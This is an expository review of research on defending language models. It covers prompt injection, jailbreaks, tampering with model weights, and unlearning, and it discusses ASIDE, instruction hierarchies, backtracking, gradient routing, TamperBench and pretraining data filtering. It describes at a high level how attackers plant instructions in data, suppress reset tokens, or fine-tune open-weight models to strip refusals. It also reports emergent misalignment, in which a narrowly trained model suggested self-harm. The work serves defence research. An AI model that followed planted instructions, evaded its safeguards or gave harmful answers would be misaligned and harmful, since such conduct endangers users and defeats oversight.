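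*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a database engine can keep commands and data apart because a query has a grammar. Natural language has no grammar that separates the two, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection if it embeds instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out a low attack success rate, and it does not show that a model with some separation is safe.

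### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each token two possible representations. If the token belongs to an instruction, the model uses its embedding as usual. If it belongs to data, the model first rotates the embedding by 90 degrees. To do this, it splits the numbers in the embedding into pairs and turns each pair:

(x, y) → (−y, x)

A token with the two-number embedding (3, 4) keeps that vector in an instruction and becomes (−4, 3) in data. Both vectors have a length of 5, and they are perpendicular because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but the same rotation applies to each pair of numbers. Since it turns all data tokens the same way, it preserves the distances and angles between them. "Cat" stays as close to "dog" as before, so the model can still use what it learned about words in pretraining.

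The rotation is fixed in advance, so it adds no parameters, and the model only has to learn how to use it. Using a second embedding table for data instead would add about 525 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 numbers per embedding. Learning those parameters would take a great deal of text with every token's role labelled, and text from the web has no such labels.

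The application labels text according to where it came from. In an email assistant, the user's request is labelled as an instruction and every email as data. An attacker who sends an email cannot change its label, whatever the email says.

Zverev and colleagues tested six pretrained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on about 51,800 ordinary examples, each with an instruction, an input and a good answer. The training set contained no attacks or safety examples, so any gain in robustness would have to come from the architecture. They compared ASIDE with a plain model that had the same training, marker tokens around the instructions and data, and a prompt explaining which was which.

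They also compared it with instructional segment embeddings, which Wu and colleagues proposed in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024). This method adds one of four learned vectors to each token's embedding, depending on the rank of the token's source. If the vector for data were (0.5, −0.5), a data token with the embedding (3, 4) would become (3.5, 3.5).

To measure separation, Zverev and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of 9,160 inputs. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE scored higher than the plain version of all six models, with gains ranging from 12.3 percentage points on Llama 2 7B to 44.1 on Mistral 7B. Segment embeddings brought no consistent gain. On Qwen3 8B, the plain model scored 45.3%, segment embeddings 34.7% and ASIDE 71.4%.

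The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six models. In the first four tests, a third party plants an instruction in the data. In the other four, the user tries to override the application's rules.

| Test | Plain model | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in ordinary text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| Planted in code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| Structured-query benchmark, standard form | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
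| Structured-query benchmark, varied form | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |
| User seeks access without the code | 45.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| User seeks a secret password | 56.1% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| User seeks a forbidden word | 73.1% | 75.4% | 70.3% |
| User tries to break simple rules | 72.1% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

ASIDE's gains are uneven across models. On the varied form of the structured-query benchmark, almost all of the improvement came from Qwen3 and Mistral. On the other four models, the average attack success rate fell only from 50.2% to 49.4%. Attacks by users still succeeded between a third and three quarters of the time. The tests used fixed collections of attacks, not adaptive ones.

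How much usefulness is lost depends on the measure. When a judge model compared answers with those of an older GPT model, ASIDE won 75.6% of the time on average and the plain model 76.1%. Segment embeddings did best on all six models, with an average of 80.4%. A second measure, how often a model carries out the instructions it should, fell from 45.0% to 25.3% on Mistral and from 70.3% to 63.0% on Llama 3.1, but rose on Qwen3. Zverev and colleagues attribute the Mistral drop to a brittle test. The drop could also explain part of Mistral's large gain in robustness, since a model that carries out fewer instructions overall will carry out fewer planted ones.

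There is good evidence that the rotation itself makes the difference. When Zverev and colleagues gave planted text the embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else, ASIDE models followed it almost twice as often. They also trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens by their activations. At the first layer, the classifiers were perfectly accurate for both ASIDE and segment embeddings. In later layers, accuracy fell to about the level of a plain model for segment embeddings but stayed higher for ASIDE. The network seems to undo much of an added vector as it processes the text, but less of a rotation.

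### Reserved markers and ranked sources

Other defences keep the standard embeddings and train the model to respect labels in its input. Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed one such defence, structured queries (StruQ), in 2024. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a secure front end that puts instructions and data into separate channels, and fine-tuning that teaches the model to follow only the instruction channel. Reserved markers separate the channels, and the front end can delete any copies of them from untrusted text.

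*SecAlign* (2024) replaced this fine-tuning with preference optimisation, and its successor *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes the procedure. The developer takes an example task and inserts an instruction from another task at a random position in the example's data. The original model answers the two tasks separately. The developer then uses DPO to train the model to prefer its answer to the real task over its answer to the planted one.

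If the real task is to summarise a product review and the planted task is to name the capital of France, the summary is the preferred answer and "Paris" is the rejected one. Because the model wrote both answers, training does not push it to imitate another writer's style. The trained model needs no more computation per request than the original.

The instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, ranks the system prompt highest, followed by the developer, the user and the output of tools such as web search. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the original training taught models to follow lower-ranked requests that fit with higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflict. If the system prompt limits an assistant to cookery, for example, the assistant should follow a user's request for shorter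 answers but ignore a request for legal advice.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge* why an instruction hierarchy is difficult to train. A model may fail because it misjudged which instruction ranks higher or because it could not follow the instruction at all, and it may learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. After reinforcement learning on their dataset, with new attacks generated during training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, which still leaves about one failure in 17. The model lost little capability. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* makes the training signal cleaner by using pairs of text-processing instructions that a program can carry out exactly, so nobody has to judge which instruction an answer obeyed.

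All these methods guarantee something about the label on a piece of text, but they only make it likely that the model will act on that label.

| Method | What the design guarantees | What training makes likely |
|---|---|---|
| Structured queries | Untrusted text stays in the data channel | The model follows only the instruction channel |
| SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign | The application marks which text is data | The model answers the real task, not the planted one |
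| Instruction hierarchy | Each message carries the rank of its source | The higher rank wins when instructions conflict |
| Segment embeddings | Every token carries a vector for its rank | Later layers keep and use that vector |
| ASIDE | The model rotates every data token | Later layers treat rotated tokens as material to process |

These guarantees hold only if the software labels the text correctly. Even then, a language model passes instructions and data through the same layers. The data must influence the answer for the model to summarise it, but nothing in the network prevents the model from also following instructions contained in the data.

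It is also unclear how much the rotation would add to a model that already had SecAlign or hierarchy training. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining the rotation with such training, but they tested it only on models without any training against attacks. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that structured queries need a changed interface and a retrained model. ASIDE needs both too, so a business that rents a closed model has to wait for the provider to adopt either defence.

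### Whose request, and which requests

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would only determine whose requests the model obeys. A user's open request for a weapon is an instruction, so whether the model complies still depends on its safety training.

The instruction hierarchy does a little more against harmful requests than the other methods here, because if the system prompt forbids a subject, a harmful request about it conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. This may partly explain why unsafe behaviour in GPT-5-Mini fell from 6.6% to 0.7% after Guo and colleagues' training. But it only works if the system prompt contains such a rule and the model recognises that the request breaks it.

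Separating instructions from data also works best when it is obvious which is which. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges and left out general-purpose chatbots, whose users often paste a document and a request into the same message. Separation does not protect against false information either, since a CV with invented qualifications can mislead a recruiter's model without containing any instructions.

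A defence against the user's own harmful requests has to deal with the content of the answer, or with the knowledge behind it.

### Taking back an answer

A model normally cannot withdraw a token it has produced. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, add a reset token to the vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model recognise the problem. The network hardly changes, but the software around it must be able to withdraw tokens the model has already produced.

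The model learns to reset in two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The fine-tuning examples are like those in recovery training, with the reset token placed between the unsafe beginning and the safe answer. The loss leaves out the unsafe beginning, so training does not make the model more likely to produce it. In the DPO stage, some preference pairs rank an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer above the full unsafe answer. Other pairs train the model not to abandon an answer that was already safe. The DPO stage was essential, since Llama-3-8B reset on harmful requests 0.2% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 49.9% of the time after DPO.

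The table compares backtracking with ordinary training on the same data. The adaptive attack is designed to produce an unsafe answer while suppressing the reset token.

| Unsafe answers | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Llama-3-8B, backtracking | Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | Gemma-2-2B, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 5.2% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Forced openings | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
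| Computer-optimised prompts | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| Adapted hand-written jailbreaks | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| Adaptive attack | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |

The adaptive attack is difficult because the reset token must stay unlikely at every position in the answer. Backtracking was weakest against adapted hand-written jailbreaks, perhaps because they differ so much from anything in the training data. It also helped against repeated requests. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each harmful request, the ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of requests, compared with 16% for the backtracking model.

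On harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first useful text, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. All of these results are for attackers who cannot change the reset token's probability. Anyone running a downloaded copy of the model could block the token or read the discarded text.

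If a model has written pages of good code and one offensive comment, discarding the whole answer wastes the good code. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets a model go back to any point and replace only the harmful part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplify the command. The model names the kind of violation and then the number of tokens to delete.

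Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers with harmful passages inserted, so the correct number of tokens is known. In the RL stage, another model checks each answer. The reward is 1 for a clean answer or a successful correction, −0.2 for a failed correction, −0.5 for a needless one and −1 for an uncorrected violation.

Across five Gemma and Llama models, the success rate of harmful requests fell from between 24% and 28% to 1% or 2%. With circuit breakers, the rate on the same requests was 17% to 21%. The success rate of an attack that inserts harmful material partway through an answer fell from between 68% and 81% to between 3% and 7%. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within half a point of the original, though those tests don't measure whether the models refuse more harmless requests.

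The models depend heavily on being able to backtrack. In one test, attacks succeeded 24% of the time against the original model and 1% of the time against the full method. When Sel and colleagues prevented the trained model from producing the backtrack command, the rate rose to 18%. RL had therefore taught the model mainly to correct violations and much less to avoid them, possibly because a corrected answer gets the same reward as one that never contained a violation.

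*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning models, training them to recover when their chain of thought becomes unsafe. In one example, the original model's chain of thought begins by planning a harmful article, while the trained model's begins by assessing whether the request is safe and leads to a refusal. This suggests that training a model to recover from unsafe reasoning can also teach it to avoid such reasoning, but a single example is weak evidence.

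### Putting dangerous knowledge where it can be removed

Backtracking leaves a model's knowledge intact. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a method intended to control where in the network knowledge is stored. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on the example, so that text on a dangerous subject changes only a chosen region. The developer can later delete that region.

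Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and treated biology as the dangerous subject. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology adjusted only the reserved weights. For a sample of articles labelled as something else, they switched off the reserved weights, which taught the rest of the network to work without them. They trained the whole model normally on the remaining text. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

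The method tolerates missing labels, which is its main advantage over removing documents from the pretraining data. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject also tends to adjust mainly those weights. In a smaller experiment on removing Spanish, 144 million tokens of Spanish text had no label. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish text.

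In the Wikipedia model, relearning biology to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology text. After a standard unlearning method, which scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject, it took only 13 million. Selective gradient masking made training about 5% to 6% less efficient. The models were very small, though, and neither Spanish nor general biology is dangerous knowledge.

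Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, moved closer to realistic conditions. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. The output of the layer is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + …

where h_in is the layer's input, E_core is the main part of the layer, which is always on, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Four switches give 16 combinations, so a provider could serve a virology laboratory and the general public from the same model. Training a separate model for each of the five access profiles in the study would have cost five times as much.

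Roland and colleagues measure how much a model still knows about a subject as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give equally good predictions on it. With half of the labels missing, the figure for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with data filtering. Even the GRAM figure is far from zero, partly because general knowledge of language and science helps to predict any technical text. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened as models grew to 5 billion parameters. They do not know whether later instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation.

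Both methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The paper's method, REX, copies the eight experts per layer that the model uses most for hazardous text relative to general text. Further training on hazardous text adjusts only the copies, while the model processes general text without them. Additional loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies. The developer then removes the copies and applies a light round of unlearning to the remaining model.

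On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, the Qwen3.5 model scored 80.8% with the removable experts and 32.4% without them. The general knowledge score fell from 82.4% in the original model to 77.2%, with more than half of the loss in biology and health. In another model, Intern-S2, most of the drop in the hazardous biology score came from the unlearning step. Removing the experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and unlearning lowered it further to 29.6%.

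After further fine-tuning, the REX version of Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on hazardous biology, compared with 78.3% for the best competing method. However, Jin and colleagues did this fine-tuning with the removable experts attached to absorb any hazardous knowledge, and took them out afterwards. The result is relevant to a developer who wants to keep improving a model before release, but much less relevant to cases where someone else downloads the stripped model and retrains it.

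Removal works best for knowledge that is separate from what legitimate users need. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean split may be impossible where the two overlap heavily. Removal also does not affect information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could still supply the missing material there for the model to use.

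## Does built-in safety survive further training of the model?

No defence stored in a model's weights, including refusals, circuit breakers and the removal of dangerous knowledge before release, stops someone who later obtains the model from training it further.

### Who can retrain a model

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

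Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. The customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private copy, so the provider keeps the weights and controls the training. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service. It closed the service to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. According to the software company Tessl, customers could still fine-tune Google and Anthropic models through cloud platforms when OpenAI announced the change.

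### Why refusals are easy to remove

A modest amount of further training can remove a model's refusals, because the knowledge behind a harmful answer is still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. Ordinary refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so someone who retrains the model has little to undo.

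Further training can weaken a model's safety even when the person doing it intends no harm. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on school mathematics problems, and the success rate of harmful requests nearly quadrupled to 38.8%.

### TamperBench

Claims about durable defences have been hard to compare because each research group chose its own attacks and measures. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a common test of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal representations. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Two of the nine kinds of tampering fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it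 on harmful data, and one perturbs its representations without changing the weights.

TamperBench measures harm with StrongREJECT, which here runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more complete and convincing answers to harmful requests. It measures utility as accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 versions of the attack and kept the most harmful result that lowered accuracy by no more than a tenth of its starting value, so a model that started at 45% had to keep at least 40.5%. Without this limit, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may comply with every request but give little practical help.

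Every model scored above 0.74 for harm after at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak, was usually the most damaging class of attack. In a smaller experiment with harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so the larger model was no safer.

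The added defences helped little. TAR, which simulates tampering during safety training, lowered the worst harm score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But the TAR model's accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the accuracy of the Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet malicious attacks produced average harm scores of at least 0.70. Four others, including Booster, left that average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

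Some defences worked against a weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. After tuning, Booster lowered the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or above. Defences like Booster may therefore be more useful for models fine-tuned through a provider's service, where the provider can limit the length of training and screen out most harmful examples, than for downloaded copies, where nobody can impose those limits.

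### Preparing a model for harmful training

Booster and an older method, Vaccine, both try to make a model's safety withstand further training. They do this during the original safety training, before anyone else has access to the model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods as VaccineBooster.

Like latent adversarial training, Vaccine perturbs the model's internal vectors and teaches it to refuse anyway. It targets the outputs of the attention layers, here called embeddings, because harmful fine-tuning shifts them. If h is an embedding and g is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to it, the shifted embedding is

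h̃ = h + ρ g/‖g‖

The gradient points in the direction that makes refusal least likely, and ρ sets the length of the shift. If the embedding h is (1, 2), the gradient g is (3, 4) and ρ is 2, then the gradient has length 5, the shift is (1.2, 1.6), and the new embedding is (2.2, 3.6).

Booster tries to make harmful training less effective. At each step, it computes the gradient g_harm that an attacker would follow to make harmful answers more likely. It takes a small trial step in the attacker's direction, computes the gradient again as g̃_harm, and then restores the weights. The final update uses

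g_final = g_safe + λ(g_harm − g̃_harm)

where g_safe comes from ordinary safety training and λ sets the strength of the defence. The term in brackets approximates the gradient of the attacker's progress, so training reduces that progress. Suppose the trial step lowers the loss on harmful answers from 3.0 to 2.0 in one version of the model and from 3.0 to 2.9 in another. Booster favours the second version, where an attacker would need more steps to get the same result.

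VaccineBooster computes g_safe with the shifted embeddings and adds Booster's term. Each training step takes about four times as much computation as usual, but later fine-tuning and ordinary use take no more than before. Akram and colleagues applied the three methods to Llama-2-7B, and all three resulting models refused every test request. They then fine-tuned each model on 500 harmful examples.

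| Defence | Requests refused after the attack | Harm according to OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |

Akram and colleagues see a possible trade-off, in which shifting embeddings makes the content of answers safer, while weakening harmful gradients preserves refusals. The evidence is thin because they used ten test requests and trained each model once. A second run of VaccineBooster refused 40% of requests instead of 20%. They also left out an undefended model, so the table does not show how much any method helped. TamperBench is a much stronger test of Booster, and Booster failed there against full-strength attacks.

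### Safeguards during a customer's training

A provider that runs the training for its customers can also intervene while it happens. One reason to intervene is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In the original example, researchers trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a model that merely stops refusing harmful requests, because here the model gives harmful answers to harmless questions on subjects that the narrow training didn't cover.

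Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested safeguards against it in a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine or security, and then asked general questions. They compared several safeguards:

- A KL penalty keeps the model's token probabilities close to those of the original.
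- LDIFS, a related penalty, keeps its activations close to the original ones.
- Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training. The weights then have less reason to move in that direction, and the provider removes it afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting uses a system prompt during training that tells the model it is malicious, for a similar reason.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary, well-behaved examples, here equal to 5% of the customer's data.

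Kaczér and colleagues improved interleaving by choosing examples that a misaligned model predicts much less well than an aligned one does. They scored each example as (L_mis − L_aligned)/L_aligned, where L is the answer's average loss per token. For example, a loss of 1.5 for the misaligned model and 1.0 for the aligned model gives a score of 0.5. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so they removed them.

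The table shows misaligned answers to general questions and scores on three legitimate tasks. The figures for misaligned answers are averages over the four kinds of bad data for the 7-billion-parameter model. The arithmetic task swaps the meanings of the operators, so the model has to unlearn the usual rules. The Faroese task is to answer questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. The mathematics task uses a smaller Qwen model, trained with reinforcement learning.

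| Safeguard | Misaligned answers | New arithmetic rules | Faroese questions | Mathematics with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 34.0% | 39.5% | Not tested |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 35.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
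| Interleaving, chosen examples | 1.0% | 35.7% | 40.3% | Not tested |

The KL penalty discourages any large change in behaviour, good or bad, so the model could not learn the new arithmetic. Persona steering was harmless in supervised training, but after RL it left the model below the 66.3% it had previously scored in mathematics. Steering towards an evil persona probably spoils the answers that the model learns from in RL. Both methods also interfered with the narrow task, which matters if a customer has a legitimate reason to train on flawed code. The KL penalty roughly halved how often the model gave the bad answers it was trained to give, while chosen examples left that rate unchanged.

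Interleaving with chosen examples performed best overall, but about 13% of the resulting model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 1% under the KL penalty. Most of the figures come from single runs. Kaczér and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting worked better on the 32-billion-parameter model.

Stopping fine-tuning early can be enough to prevent broad misbehaviour (emergent misalignment). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined copies of models saved throughout fine-tuning on insecure code and found that they had learned, on average, 93% of the task before the misbehaviour appeared. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, the provider could have stopped beforehand and kept at least 90% of what the model learned. Early stopping adds no term to the training loss, but the provider has to test for misalignment repeatedly during each job.

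### Removing knowledge after pretraining

All these safeguards are meant to preserve good behaviour in a model that could still do harm. Removing the model's refusals would achieve much less if it lacked the relevant knowledge. A common unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains a finished model so that its activations on an unwanted subject resemble a random vector, while its activations on other subjects stay as they were.

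RMU can make a model look very ignorant, but the effect does not last when the model is trained further. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) applied RMU to medical knowledge and then fine-tuned the model on medical text. Its prediction errors fell steeply almost at once, whereas a model that had lost the knowledge should have had to relearn it gradually. This suggests that RMU mostly disrupts access to knowledge that is still in the weights.

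### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and tested the models on fairly harmless proxy knowledge. A program first checks each document against a list of key terms and keeps any with fewer than two matches, about 92% of the documents. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as too close to the unwanted subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model.

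The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the first 500 billion, they used only the keyword stage and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the total. For the final 50 billion, they compared this strict filter with the full pipeline, which removed about half as many documents.

The filtered models knew much less about the target subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier defences typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

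The protection gained from withstanding 10,000 steps of further training depends on whether an attacker lacks computing power or suitable data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had the data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing costs. O'Brien and colleagues agree that extra steps cost little and expect data to be the main obstacle. The proxy dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous data could be harder to assemble.

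Models trained on filtered data can still use information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, they did well on questions about the subject that had been filtered out. Adding circuit breakers made the models worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Training the filtered models on deliberately false biology as a further defence brought no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the subject.

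### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a useful article may contain only a few sentences on an unwanted subject. They removed medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Restoring the medical knowledge by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU. The filtered models were slightly worse at biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep.

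The token-filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model. To do this, it only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. The document-filtered model learned this less well and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how much fine-tuning it then took for a model with about 1 billion parameters to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. The last two columns show the change in loss compared with the unfiltered model, so higher numbers mean more damage.

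| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | General text | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone, up from 3 times in a model with 113 million parameters. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. These figures are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical prose as well as an unfiltered model is a different test from answering questions about specific facts. But they show that how durable filtering appears depends heavily on the measure.

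Filtering was also cheap to reverse in specialised biological models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein-sequence models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the largest models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with almost no change for other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time.

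Results on production models are less clear because developers publish few details of their filters. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering and less well for niche topics. Like removable modules, it may also be less effective where harmful and beneficial knowledge overlap, as in cybersecurity. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) nevertheless ranks filtering among the most durable defences and recommends combining it with others.

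### Teaching safety in pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works less well on tendencies such as toxicity than on precise facts, because those facts come from a few documents, while a model can pick up a tendency almost anywhere in its training data. Safety pretraining is therefore meant to change what the model learns from harmful text.

Maini and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. They had another model rewrite moderately harmful text with an explanation of its context and risks, which produced about 100 billion tokens. They turned the worst text into conversations where an assistant refuses a request, and then into educational articles about why such requests are wrong. After pretraining, every model received the same kind of safety training and was then fine-tuned on school mathematics.

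| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe, perhaps because it never learned to recognise harmful material. Maini and colleagues then inserted a special warning token throughout unsafe passages. When the trained model writes, the software can discard continuations that are likely to lead to that token. The full method reduced the attack success rate to 8.4%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the token only during later fine-tuning. Scores on standard capability tests were similar to those of a model trained on ordinary web text.

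*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also adds synthetic text to the pretraining mixture. It reports that this complements later safety training and has only a marginal effect on general capability.

The *Safety Pretraining* results come from fine-tuning on harmless data, which is an easier test than a deliberate attack. Anyone running a downloaded copy could also skip the step that discards risky continuations. O'Brien and colleagues tried fine-tuning attacks on several of the *Safety Pretraining* models and found that these models were not consistently more resistant than models trained on unfiltered data.

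## How do these defences compare with processing the input?

Someone who retrains a downloaded model can undo most of the defences its developer built in. But many people use models through a provider's service, where the weights stay on the provider's machines and every prompt passes through software that can reject it, alter it or add to it before it reaches the model.

### Rejecting or rewording the prompt

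A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model gives a very low probability. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability of a token. If the tokens of an ordinary question typically have a probability of 0.05, its perplexity is 20. A string of unrelated fragments with a typical probability of 0.0002 has a perplexity of 5,000, so a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would reject it.

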